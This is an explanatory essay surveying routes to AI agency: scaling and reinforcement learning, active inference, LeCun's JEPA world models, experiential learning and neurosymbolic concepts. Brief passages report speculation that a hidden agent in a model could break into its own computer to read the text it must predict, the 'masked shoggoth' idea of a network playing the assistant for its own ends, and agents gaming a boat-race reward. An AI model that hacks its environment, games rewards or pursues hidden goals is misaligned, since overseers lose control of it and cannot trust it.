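People on AI forums have argued for years about step 5, the move from simulating an agent to being one. In a comment on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a fictional debate about the risks of language models, one reader saw no evidence that GPT-4 had an inner agent with its own goals, or any sign that models were moving towards one as they improved from GPT-2 to GPT-4. On this view, a model can get better at simulating agents without acquiring goals, just as a program that simulates football matches can improve without wanting either team to win. The additional intelligence goes straight into predicting text, because "the loss function does not require the model to be an agent".

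Another commenter replied with the example of a text that gives the scrambled code a computer produced from a random password, then asks for the password. Nobody can practically work backwards from such a code. The best way to predict the next words would be to try vast numbers of passwords on a computer, or to pay the writer five dollars for the answer. A person who could step away from the task might do either, but a model that has to answer at once can't. The commenter concluded that agency is an ordinary part of human intelligence, so pretraining alone won't reach the human level. Someone replied that training never allows such detours, but that GPT-4 could probably suggest these plans if told that a detour was available.

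The exchange counts against the strict claim that pretraining is enough, because pretraining never gives the model a chance to go and find something out. It counts much less against the broad claim, because a harness can give the model that chance.

A third commenter worried that training might favour a hidden agent after all, because such an agent could break into the computer it runs on, read the text it is supposed to predict, and get a perfect score. But training changes a network in small steps and keeps the changes that reduce error. Half of a plan to break in does not reduce error, so it is hard to see how the ability would start to develop.

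*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks and colleagues, compares the network to an author and the AI assistant to a character. They think it makes more sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the character. At one extreme, the network can be seen as an operating system that runs the character and has no purposes of its own. At the other, it is a "masked shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which plays the assistant for its own reasons. Marks and colleagues leave open whether any agency exists outside the character. A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked whether such agency might emerge once developers use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

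*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* proposes another route from simulator to agent. Language models now write some of the text that later models learn from. A model trained on more and more of its own writing may learn to recognise and represent itself, and its predictions then affect the data it has to predict. This loop is slow because it depends on people publishing the text and developers training a new model.

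The difference between simulating active intelligence and having it matters more for some of its marks than for others. A model that simulates a technician planning a repair produces a real plan, which a householder may be able to use to fix a boiler. The model can also really seek information this way, as long as a harness makes the measurements. But it can write a convincing story about a technician who learns from her mistake without changing itself, so the lesson is lost unless the harness keeps notes or someone trains the model again.

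### The strongest form in 2026

The best current version of the case defines scaling broadly, to include reinforcement learning and a harness. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 overview from Transformer, credits much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code and mathematical proofs.

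Reinforcement learning needs pretraining because a model gets no reward if it never succeeds. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, it has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. At one in a million, the chance is 0.02 per cent. Patel's believer used this point in 2023 to argue that training could raise a success rate from 1 in 100 to 10 in 100 and then 90 in 100, after which developers could move on to harder problems.

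The dispute about simulation also applies less to this version, because the reward depends on whether an action worked instead of whether it resembles what a person would have written. A model can therefore become better than the writers it learned from, and it is trained on the consequences of its own actions.

Dario Amodei holds this view, but others at leading laboratories are less sure. According to the publication Transformer, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", but he sees a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Ilya Sutskever thinks the field has returned to an "age of research", now with much bigger computers. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer to study new architectures. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language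 models.

OpenAI could hire Shazeer and still expect scaling to keep working, because a new architecture might get more from the same computation, as the transformer did. Believers in scaling would welcome that. Needing a new idea to give models a lasting memory, or to let them learn during use, would be a bigger concession. Even Patel's 2023 forecast of a 70 per cent chance of AGI by 2040 assumed better algorithms and hardware as well as scaling.

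### Running out of text

The most common practical objection is that there isn't enough text. If developers can't increase $D$, the data term in the formula for $L$ stays the same however large they make the network. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, and that developers would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

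How much this matters depends on the goal. If the 2024 fit still held so far beyond the data it was based on, training on 300 trillion tokens would leave a data term of only about 0.01, but small errors add up over a long text. Patel's sceptic wanted a model that could write a whole scientific paper indistinguishable from a person's, and calculated that this would take about 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist.

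Developers can stretch the supply of training data by repeating text and by adding images, sound and video. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using new text, although the benefit fades with further repetition. Neither method comes close to multiplying the supply by 100,000, so in 2023 the believer had to hope that models could learn from data they generated themselves, and the sceptic could answer that nobody had shown this working at scale.

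Developers have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of training, and this is now the main reply. Each attempt at a problem produces new data, and checking the result shows which attempts are worth learning from. DeepMind's AlphaZero had already learned chess entirely from games against itself and beaten one of the strongest chess programs.

The reply works best where results can be checked quickly. A program can test a proof or a piece of code within seconds, but it may take a winter to find out whether a heating repair was good. Transformer notes that models still struggle in open-ended situations where it is hard to tell which action deserves the reward. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed go further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast episode, and call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex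 than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting what it has learned against the real world.

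## Active inference: the case for building action into the model

An agent that keeps correcting its knowledge against the real world has to act as well as predict. Active inference treats prediction and action as parts of one process. The neuroscientist Karl Friston of University College London and his colleagues developed it as a theory of brains, and some of them now use it to design machines. In this theory, an agent has a generative model, as a chatbot does, but the model also predicts what the agent would observe after the actions it could take. The agent then acts to bring about the observations it prefers.

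### Inferring hidden causes

A mouse that hears rustling doesn't observe what caused it, which could be the wind or a cat. In the theory, the agent's model gives a probability $p(o,s)$ to each combination of an observation $o$ and a hidden cause $s$. The agent also has a current belief $q(s)$ about the cause. The ideal belief would follow from Bayes' rule, but calculating it means adding up over every possible cause, and there are usually far too many. The agent therefore starts with a rough belief and adjusts it to reduce a quantity called variational free energy:

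$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big] - \ln p(o).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by the agent's belief. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far that belief is from the ideal one and is never negative. The last term, $-\ln p(o)$, is how surprising the observation is under the model. Pretraining a language model reduces the same measure of error.

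Suppose food is equally likely to be in the left or the right of two boxes, and a cue points to the correct box 90 per cent of the time. The cue points left. Under the model, the probability that the cue points left and the food is on the left is 0.45, and the probability that the cue points left and the food is on the right is 0.05. If the agent still believes that the two boxes are equally likely, $F$ is 1.20. If it becomes 90 per cent confident in the left box, $F$ falls to its minimum, 0.69. This is the surprise of seeing the cue point left, which had a probability of one half.

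An agent can't reduce the surprise itself by changing a belief. It can revise its model to predict better next time, or act to change what it observes. *From pixels to planning* (Friston, Heins, Verbelen and colleagues, 2025) applies this even to simple movements. In its account, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already moving instead of sending the arm a command, and reflexes make the prediction come true.

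### Choosing between plans

The formula for $F$ needs an observation that the agent has already made. To choose a plan, the agent has to consider observations it might make later, and average over them. For a plan $\pi$, the expected free energy is

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid o,\pi) - \ln q(s\mid\pi)\big]}_{\text{information gained}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln p(o\mid C)\big]}_{\text{preferred outcomes reached}}.$$

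The agent picks the plan with the lowest $G$. The first term compares the agent's beliefs about the hidden cause before and after the observation, so a plan does better the more the agent would learn from it. In the second term, $C$ stands for the agent's preferences, which the theory expresses as probabilities, with preferred observations having high probability. A warm-blooded animal, for example, gives a high probability to a normal body temperature, and it shivers or moves into the sun when its temperature falls.

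The agent can now either open a box immediately or read the cue first. It can open only one box. Its preferences assign a probability of 0.98 to finding food and 0.02 to finding an empty box, and reading the cue carries no penalty. Information is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

| Nats | Open a box at once | Read the cue, then open the box it points to |
|---|---|---|
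| Chance of food | 50% | 90% |
| Information from the cue | 0 | 0.368 |
| Information from opening the box | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Expected cost of the outcome | 1.966 | 0.409 |
| **Expected free energy, $G$** | **1.273** | **−0.284** |

Reading the cue reduces the agent's uncertainty by about 0.37 nats, from 0.69 at the start to 0.33 when the agent is 90 per cent sure. It also raises the chance of food from 50 to 90 per cent. The plan that includes the cue has the lower $G$, so the agent reads the cue first.

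### Would a reward-maximising planner read the cue too?

A planner that gets 1 for food and 0 for an empty box would read the cue if it looked two steps ahead, because it expects 0.9 from reading the cue and 0.5 from guessing. It doesn't need a term for information. The table supports this objection, because both plans yield the same 0.693 nats and the whole difference between them comes from the outcomes. Guessing yields as much information as reading the cue because opening a box reveals where the food was, though by then the knowledge is useless.

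Friston and colleagues accept the overlap in *From pixels to planning*, where they count Bayesian decision theory, which picks the action with the lowest expected loss, among the special cases of minimising $G$. A defender can add that the information term helps an agent that can't look far ahead. If both agents consider only the next step, the reward planner opens a box because reading brings no immediate reward. The active inference agent reads because $G$ is lower for reading (−0.368) than for opening a box (1.273). Agents often can't look far ahead, since ten possible actions at each step make ten billion possible plans of ten steps.

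But an agent that values information for its own sake can also waste time on it. If a screen next to the boxes shows the result of an unrelated coin toss, and the agent's model includes the coin, the screen provides 0.69 nats of information against the cue's 0.37. An agent that looks one step ahead will therefore watch the coin. Designers of reinforcement learning systems can also add a bonus for exploring. Active inference measures information and preferences in a common unit, so the designer does not have to set the bonus separately. The designer still has to decide how strongly the agent prefers food, and that choice determines how much food it will give up for information.

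### Parts that exchange messages

A realistic model has many hidden causes, and engineers usually build it from connected parts. *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (2022) mentions factor graphs as one common form. Each node represents one relationship, such as "the cue is usually right", and nodes that involve the same unknown quantity are linked. Linked nodes exchange messages, each of which summarises what one side of the graph implies about the shared quantity.

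In the food example, one node holds the starting assumption and sends 50:50 for left and right. The node for the cue sends 90:10. Multiplying these messages and rescaling gives the agent's belief, 90 per cent for the left. The designer can add a second, independent cue without changing the other nodes. If it is equally reliable and also points left, its node sends another 90:10. The two cue messages multiply to 0.81:0.01, which raises the belief to almost 99 per cent for the left.

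RxInfer, a free software package from Bert de Vries's laboratory at Eindhoven University of Technology, automates this work. The user specifies the model, and the program builds the graph and computes the messages. It is reactive, meaning that new data triggers updates in the nodes it affects, with no fixed schedule for the whole graph. A robot's camera and its slower distance sensor can therefore send data at different rates.

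Messages can also pass between levels that work at different speeds. Friston and colleagues gave one of their models a two-minute recording of a jazz pianist, and the model compressed it into 16 events, each one bar long. The level for bars sends predictions down to the levels for shorter stretches of sound, which send back evidence about whether the predictions fit.

This is close to Simon's picture of a complex system whose parts need only summaries from one another. It gives the architectural view an exact rule for what the parts should send, which Minsky's society of mind lacked. But the parts are steps in a calculation, and a factor graph needn't correspond to modules in a brain or be an agent. Someone could use RxInfer to track a satellite, with no preferences or plans in the model. Sutton's bitter lesson also counts against the method as long as people write the parts by hand.

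### Is generative AI passive?

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston use active inference to criticise current AI. They accept that brains and generative AI both depend on generative models. But an organism's model has to predict and control what the organism will sense as a result of its own actions, and every action tests the model. They argue that the models in generative AI are passive and lack this basis for genuine understanding.

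"Passive" here describes how a system learned. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) defines passive training as training on data that someone other than the learner selected. A chatbot that uses a harness to order boiler parts may still have learned passively.

Action may matter partly because records often leave cause and effect unclear. Suppose that boilers whose owners topped up the water last month tend to have low pressure this month. Topping up might damage boilers, or leaks might cause both the topping up and the low pressure. The records fit both explanations, but someone who tops up randomly chosen boilers and then checks them can find out which is true.

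Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, add that an organism learns what matters to it through signals from its own body. Even simple animals can tell the effects of their own movements from other events. A language model, by contrast, can't choose what to read or ignore during training. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues think the usual order of training is backwards. Children first learn about objects and people by interacting with them and then attach words to what they know, whereas several robot-control systems start with a language model and add vision and movement. To follow the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile", a robot needs to know where the cup is, how to grip it and what would happen if it fell.

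A 1963 experiment with kittens supports the general idea. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other round in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws towards an approaching surface and to avoid a steep drop, but the carried ones did not. After two days of running about freely in a lit room, the carried kittens could do both. Learning through their own movement made a difference, but a short active period was enough to make up for a longer passive one.

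Many AI developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining can be followed by an active stage like this, but note that it typically takes far less time. The criticism that models learn passively therefore applies mainly to the strict claim that pretraining is enough. It doesn't conclusively refute even that claim, because the training text contains reports of countless experiments, including what happens when people top up boilers. *Shared worlds, shared minds* concedes that with sufficiently large and varied data a system might not need agency to learn a good model. But it argues that human data would then limit the system, because a system that can't experiment can't go beyond what people already know and have written down.

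The idea that active inference would make things matter to a machine also has a problem. *The Problem of Meaning* argues that the drive to minimise expected free energy could serve as an artificial agent's own standard of success. It also considers the objection that such a program might only model an autonomous creature, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence, and that real autonomy might require a living body. In the food example, the agent preferred food because someone typed in a value of 0.98. In this respect it is no more independent than a system whose developers chose its rewards.

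### Goals that reach further

In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), Pezzulo and the biologist Michael Levin start from a definition attributed to William James, that intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it. A thirsty person can open the fridge, ask a waiter or, if stranded on an island, light a fire to attract a passing ship. Pezzulo and Levin find similar flexibility in creatures and cells without human intelligence. When experimenters gave tadpoles eyes on their tails, the eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, but the tadpoles could still use them to learn visual tasks.

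They measure an agent's reach by its "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the largest goals it can pursue. A bacterium follows nearby sugar, while a person can buy sugar for a cake or work to stabilise food prices over the coming century. As a first approximation, an agent with a larger cone can solve harder problems. But the cone has several dimensions, including memory, foresight and the variety of means available, and they don't always grow together. A honeybee navigates over long distances but may not look far ahead in time. The cone is therefore an ability profile rather than a single scale, though it describes goals instead of exam subjects.

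Pezzulo and Levin derive five design principles from biology: autonomy at every scale, growth from active parts, constant rebuilding of abilities, use of the body's physical limits, and signals that let the parts organise themselves. The tadpoles are good evidence that some bodies adapt this way, but they don't show that a machine has to. Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that hopes to work on AI inspired by biology, as the article declares.

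### Tests on simple games

*From pixels to planning* includes two small tests of using active inference to build programs that play games. The group that wrote it included researchers from University College London and from VERSES, an AI company with which Friston is affiliated. Their models are "scale-free", meaning that each level uses the same procedure to summarise the one below, over progressively larger areas and longer times.

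In a game like Pong, where a paddle returns a ball, the program first moved at random for 21,280 frames. The researchers kept 1,024 of these frames, made up of stretches that began and ended with a hit and included no misses. Building a model from them took about 18 seconds on a personal computer. Because the model contained only sequences that led to a hit, it predicted a hit, and the program moved the paddle to match the prediction. The researchers then made the movements slightly unreliable and let the model keep learning for 512 exchanges with the game. For a harder game based on Breakout, in which returned balls knock out rows of targets, they kept 2,048 frames. The program occasionally missed the ball in this game but recovered when it recognised a situation that could lead to a hit.

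The Pong player learned quickly, but a count of the data it needed should include the 95 per cent of frames that the researchers threw away. Friston and colleagues declined to compare their programs with others, writing that theirs wasn't a machine learning paper. They thought it "self-evident" that their methods generally learn from fewer examples, but a comparison would have been more convincing.

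In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025), also with a team from VERSES, did make one. Their program, also called AXIOM, has four connected parts. The first groups the pixels on the screen into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types. The third learns patterns of motion such as falling or bouncing. The fourth uses the program's action and the objects near each other to predict the next pattern and the reward. AXIOM adds a component when none of its existing ones explains what is on the screen, and every 500 frames it tries to merge components. For example, it can combine several separate misses into the rule that the player loses points when a ball hits the bottom of the screen.

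The team designed ten simple games with the help of a language model and gave each program ten runs of 10,000 steps on each game. The programs used for comparison were BBF, which learns what to do without a model of the game, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model with a neural network. Higher average scores are better.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without the information term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
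| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games, tied for the best score in two and came last in two more, Cross and Drive, although the paper describes it as better or on par in every game. It used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. AXIOM still performed well when the researchers changed the objects' shapes halfway through a game. When they changed the colours, its performance dropped slightly for a while and then recovered.

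The last column is awkward for the theory because AXIOM's average was higher in eight of the ten games without the term for information gained, though many of the differences were small compared with the spread between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity led the program into informative situations where it lost points. In a longer game, it might have had time to benefit from what it learned. Over 10,000 steps, however, AXIOM's success seems to come mostly from its model of objects. Its scores changed much more when it could not merge components, falling from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

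AXIOM's designers built in the assumption that the screen shows objects that move in simple ways and seldom interact, and then designed games in which this is true. BBF and DreamerV3 had no such help, and with more practice they did improve on the games where they had seemed to play at random. AXIOM's advantage would shrink under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which divides by prior knowledge as well as experience.

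### Can any observation refute the theory?

Critics complain that active inference is flexible enough to explain anything, and its advocates see a similar breadth as a strength. According to *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference*, the theory can model anything that persists as a distinct thing over some length of time. A theory that applies to every such thing can't be refuted by finding one it doesn't fit, and it does little to distinguish the intelligent ones from the rest.

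A modeller can also adjust the preferences to fit the behaviour. If an agent ignores the cue and opens a box at once, the modeller can explain this by adding any dislike of reading the cue that is stronger than the 1.56 nats between the two plans. Leike and Hutter found a similar freedom in the measure of universal intelligence, where the right weights can give almost any behaviour a high score.

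If the modeller fixes the preferences first, however, the model can still be proved wrong. Suppose the agent's dislike of reading the cue is set at 1.7 nats. If the cue becomes 99 per cent reliable, the advantage of reading it rises to 1.91 nats, so the agent should start to read it. If it doesn't, that model has failed. But a reward-maximising planner with the same dislike would also start to read, so a correct prediction wouldn't favour active inference over reward maximisation. A better test would be whether the agent will give up a little food for information it can't use.

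The term "active inference" is so broad that even some clear predictions about it are hard to test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* proposes that what a person consciously perceives can't change without active inference, so a single change without it would challenge the theory. But active inference covers so much brain activity that an experimenter may be unable to stop it without making the person unconscious. The paper therefore derives a weaker prediction, that less active inference makes such changes slower or rarer.

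This also affects a proposal to use the theory as a test for agency. *Active Inference* (2026) borrows a method from psychiatry, in which researchers build a model that imitates the symptoms of a disorder and look for the settings that produce them. They could likewise fit an active inference model to the behaviour of any AI system and look for the beliefs, preferences and choice of plans that make it an agent. The method could describe systems in a common language, but a good fit wouldn't show that the system itself contains those beliefs and preferences, because a flexible model can imitate behaviour that arises in some other way.

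### Small systems

Both *From pixels to planning* and *AXIOM* say that active inference has mostly worked on small problems, and both try to change that. *AXIOM* leaves Atari and Minecraft to future work, although DreamerV3 had already learned to play both. Heins and colleagues hope later versions will learn the assumptions about objects that people now have to supply. In *From pixels to planning*, Friston and colleagues call their own models brittle, because a model that has kept only successful sequences can't respond to events that weren't in those sequences. They compare this to someone who has learned to ride a bicycle from one starting position and has to go back to it after falling off.

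A method's small scale today is weak evidence that it will stay small. Neural networks spent decades on modest tasks before developers had enough data and computation. But advocates of language models can point to prediction error that has kept falling as the models have grown, while results from a few ball games and ten simple games the designers made themselves provide very little evidence about whether active inference would improve in the same way.

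## World models and learning from experience: the case for other designs

Active inference is one of several proposals for building intelligent machines around a different core, and others have attracted far more money. Yann LeCun thinks language models lack an understanding of how the physical world changes. Richard Sutton and his former student David Silver think the models lack experience of their own. Yuan Cao, who used to work at DeepMind, thinks they lack explicit concepts that they can revise after training. Each diagnosis leads to a different design, and investors have backed a company pursuing each one.

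### LeCun's six modules

A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the best self-driving systems of the time needed millions of labelled examples and millions of practice runs, and still drove less reliably. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attributed the difference to what the teenager knows before the first lesson, such as that snow is slippery. He proposed a machine that would learn this background knowledge as a world model and use it to plan.

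The design has six modules. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun’s vision for creating autonomous machines* explains part of it with the example of someone who has to drive in a nail without a hammer. A robot with LeCun's design would go through these steps:

1. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task. For example, it makes perception look for heavy, solid objects.
2. Perception estimates the current state of the world, including a stone within reach.
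3. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as grasping the stone, lifting it and swinging it.
4. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action.
5. The cost module gives the predicted states a single number for "discomfort". One part of it, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and covers things like damage and wasted energy. Another part, the critic, learns to estimate future discomfort.
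6. The actor changes the sequence to reduce the cost, and the world model predicts again.
7. The robot carries out only the first action, looks at the result and starts again.

The remaining module, short-term memory, holds the current and predicted states and their costs. The modules are differentiable, which means a program can find how a small change in one module's output would affect the cost. The actor can therefore calculate which way to adjust a swing instead of trying swings at random. Most of the modules are neural networks that learn from data. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* lists the actor and the intrinsic cost as the exceptions.

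Longer tasks need planning at several levels. A cook making crêpes can predict that she will mix the batter and then fry it, but not where her hand will be in ten minutes. In LeCun's design, a higher level plans in broad steps, and each step becomes a goal for the level below. Meta AI acknowledged that much of the design was undefined, including how to train the critic and the configurator.

### Predicting states instead of pixels

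A generative model of video predicts the pixels themselves. LeCun thinks this wastes effort on details that nobody can predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next. If $x$ is one stretch of video and $y$ the next, an encoder network turns them into lists of numbers, $s_x$ and $s_y$. A predictor then tries to produce $s_y$ from $s_x$, and training reduces the distance

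$$\lVert \text{Pred}(s_x, z) - s_y \rVert.$$

The extra input $z$ represents whatever $x$ does not determine, such as whether an approaching car will turn left or right. Changing $z$ gives different plausible futures.

Suppose a ball flies past a tree with 1,000 moving leaves. The leaves contribute 1,000 units of error that no model can remove, and the ball contributes 2 units that a good model can. A model that learns to predict the ball perfectly reduces its pixel error from 1,002 to 1,000, or by 0.2 per cent. If the encoder discards the leaves, the same improvement reduces the error from 2 to zero, which gives training a much clearer signal.

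But the encoder could also leave out everything. If it turned every video into a row of zeros, the predictor would always be right without learning anything about the videos. Training must therefore prevent this collapse. LeCun's 2022 outline does this by also rewarding summaries that retain as much information as possible about the input. A later system, V-JEPA 2, takes its targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training can't adjust directly to make the prediction easier. Neither method guarantees that the summary will include a detail that matters for a later task.

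### A robot arm that plans

In *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), LeCun and his team at Meta tested part of the design on robots. They trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, which contained no record of anyone's intended actions. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a smaller network on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This network learned to predict the encoder's summary of the next frame from its summary of the current frame, the arm's position and the arm's next movement.

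To plan, a person gives the system a picture of the goal, and the encoder turns it into a summary $z_g$. The program then looks for the actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ that minimise

$$\lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where $s$ is the arm's position, $z$ here is the summary of what the camera sees, and $P$ is the predicted summary after the actions. It samples 800 candidate actions, keeps the best, samples more like them, and does this ten times. The arm makes the chosen movement and the program plans again.

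Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Octo had learned from more than a million recordings before they trained it further. Each figure below is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
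| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The arm succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it, although placing requires grasping, so details of the set-up clearly affected the figures. The team also adapted Cosmos, a generative video model, to control the arm in one laboratory. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts with the cup and 50 per cent with the box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, even though Cosmos considered only a tenth as many candidates. At that rate, a full pick-and-place attempt of 18 actions would take Cosmos over an hour and V-JEPA 2 about five minutes. This is good evidence that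 planning with summaries takes less computation, but Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so others may get better results with it.

The results provide little evidence about long-range planning. In the comparison with Cosmos, both programs planned only one action ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, and the program switched to the next picture after a fixed number of steps. The model's errors add up as it predicts further ahead. The team also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. The system had no configurator, no learned critic and no way to learn from its mistakes during the tests.

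LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in its first round. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted at the time that the company had no product or research result. The closest thing was VL-JEPA, an image and language model that LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published in December 2025. It reportedly matched the best models of slightly larger size with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, called the company an ambitious project that "starts with fundamental research", unlike start-ups that can release a product in three months (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). In September 2026, Michael Rabbat, who helped to lead the V-JEPA 2 work and now runs world models at AMI, still described a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model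 companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. He was talking about products, so AMI may have published new papers, but the robot results date from LeCun's time at Meta.

### Learning from consequences

Sutton would object that the robot arm learned from recordings of movements that people had chosen. He made a similar objection to language models in 2025, when he told Dwarkesh Patel that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. If a chatbot gives bad advice about a boiler, the conversation may end without any sign that the boiler stayed cold.

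Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out a way to learn from events as they unfold in the 1980s. In temporal difference learning, an agent keeps an estimate $V$ of the reward it can expect from each situation. When it moves from situation $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it calculates the error

$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a repair robot gets a reward of 1 for a working boiler and expects a 60 per cent chance of success. It then finds a loose valve, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. With $\gamma$ at 1, the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the robot corrects a tenth of each error, its estimate for the original situation rises from 0.60 to 0.63 before it has finished the job. Transformer notes that neuroscientists later found the same algorithm at work in the brain's dopamine system.

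Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026, and his team's AlphaZero is the best-known success of this approach. It used the same algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. In a published match of 1,000 chess games against the program Stockfish, it won 155 and lost 6. AlphaZero showed that an agent can far surpass people without imitating them, which counts against the idea that learning must start from human data.

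But AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of each game, so it could calculate exactly which position would follow any move and did not have to learn how its world worked. Every game also ended in a clear result, and AlphaZero could play new ones quickly. It played about 44 million games of chess against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned its own model of what its moves would lead to, but it too could practise quickly and get clear scores. Skill at chess also didn't make AlphaZero any better at Go, which it had to learn separately.

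In April 2026 Silver raised over $1 billion for a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. He hopes to produce superintelligence from systems that learn through experience and play, without imitating human data. Silver and Sutton had described the general idea in a 2025 essay. An agent would learn over months or years and take its rewards from measurements of the world. For example, an agent that helps someone get fitter could use the person's heart rate, sleep and step count. Ineffable had no product when the publication Transformer described it, and didn't expect one soon.

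Choosing such rewards is the hard part. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A fitness agent could similarly learn to recommend whatever raises the step count. Oh (2026) adds in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that learning from reward alone ties the agent to one task. If the task changes, the agent must relearn its behaviour, whereas a model of how the world works can serve a new goal. That is an argument for combining reinforcement learning with a world model, which Sutton accepts.

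### Concepts that can be revised

Cao argues that language models can't have truly new ideas. He compares a model to a net that developers can weave more tightly by adding data and parameters, but that will still have holes. In his view, people keep revising a graph of linked concepts, which is how they came up with ideas such as number and entropy. A trained language model can recombine what it has stored, but its parameters stay the same.

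Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, which can make concepts easier to correct. If a program's graph classes whales as fish, someone can move the link from "fish" to "mammal", and the program can immediately infer that whales breathe air and feed their young on milk. A neural network spreads such knowledge over many parameters, so changing one answer may leave related answers wrong. Explicit concepts are also easier for people to inspect.

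The rule-based programs that neural networks overtook had the same attraction. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote down their answers as hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. Cao hopes to avoid this gap by having a language model supply the knowledge and a symbolic procedure organise it.

His company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March 2026 and offers a system for generating scientific hypotheses. The company reports that when an engineer asked the system for a 3D-printed sheet that would be strong, flexible and light, it suggested a layered lattice like the scales of a butterfly's wing. Two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced something similar. The result looked passable to them, though they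 admit they aren't experts. Scientists had already been publishing papers on such lattices for decades, so the example is poor evidence of a new kind of creativity.

The argument from fixed parameters also does not show that a language model can't have new ideas. A program that never changes can keep finding previously unknown prime numbers. A language model can define a new concept in its context and use it for the rest of the conversation. It will lose the concept afterwards unless the harness saves it, so Cao's argument is more convincing as a claim about retaining new ideas.

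### Where the three designs conflict

| | LeCun | Sutton and Silver | Cao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of knowledge | Video, with a little data on actions | The agent's own actions and their rewards | A language model, with concepts that it can revise |
| What people build in | Six modules and a fixed intrinsic cost | A learning method and a source of reward | A symbolic procedure |
| Company | AMI Labs | Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Unreasonable Labs |

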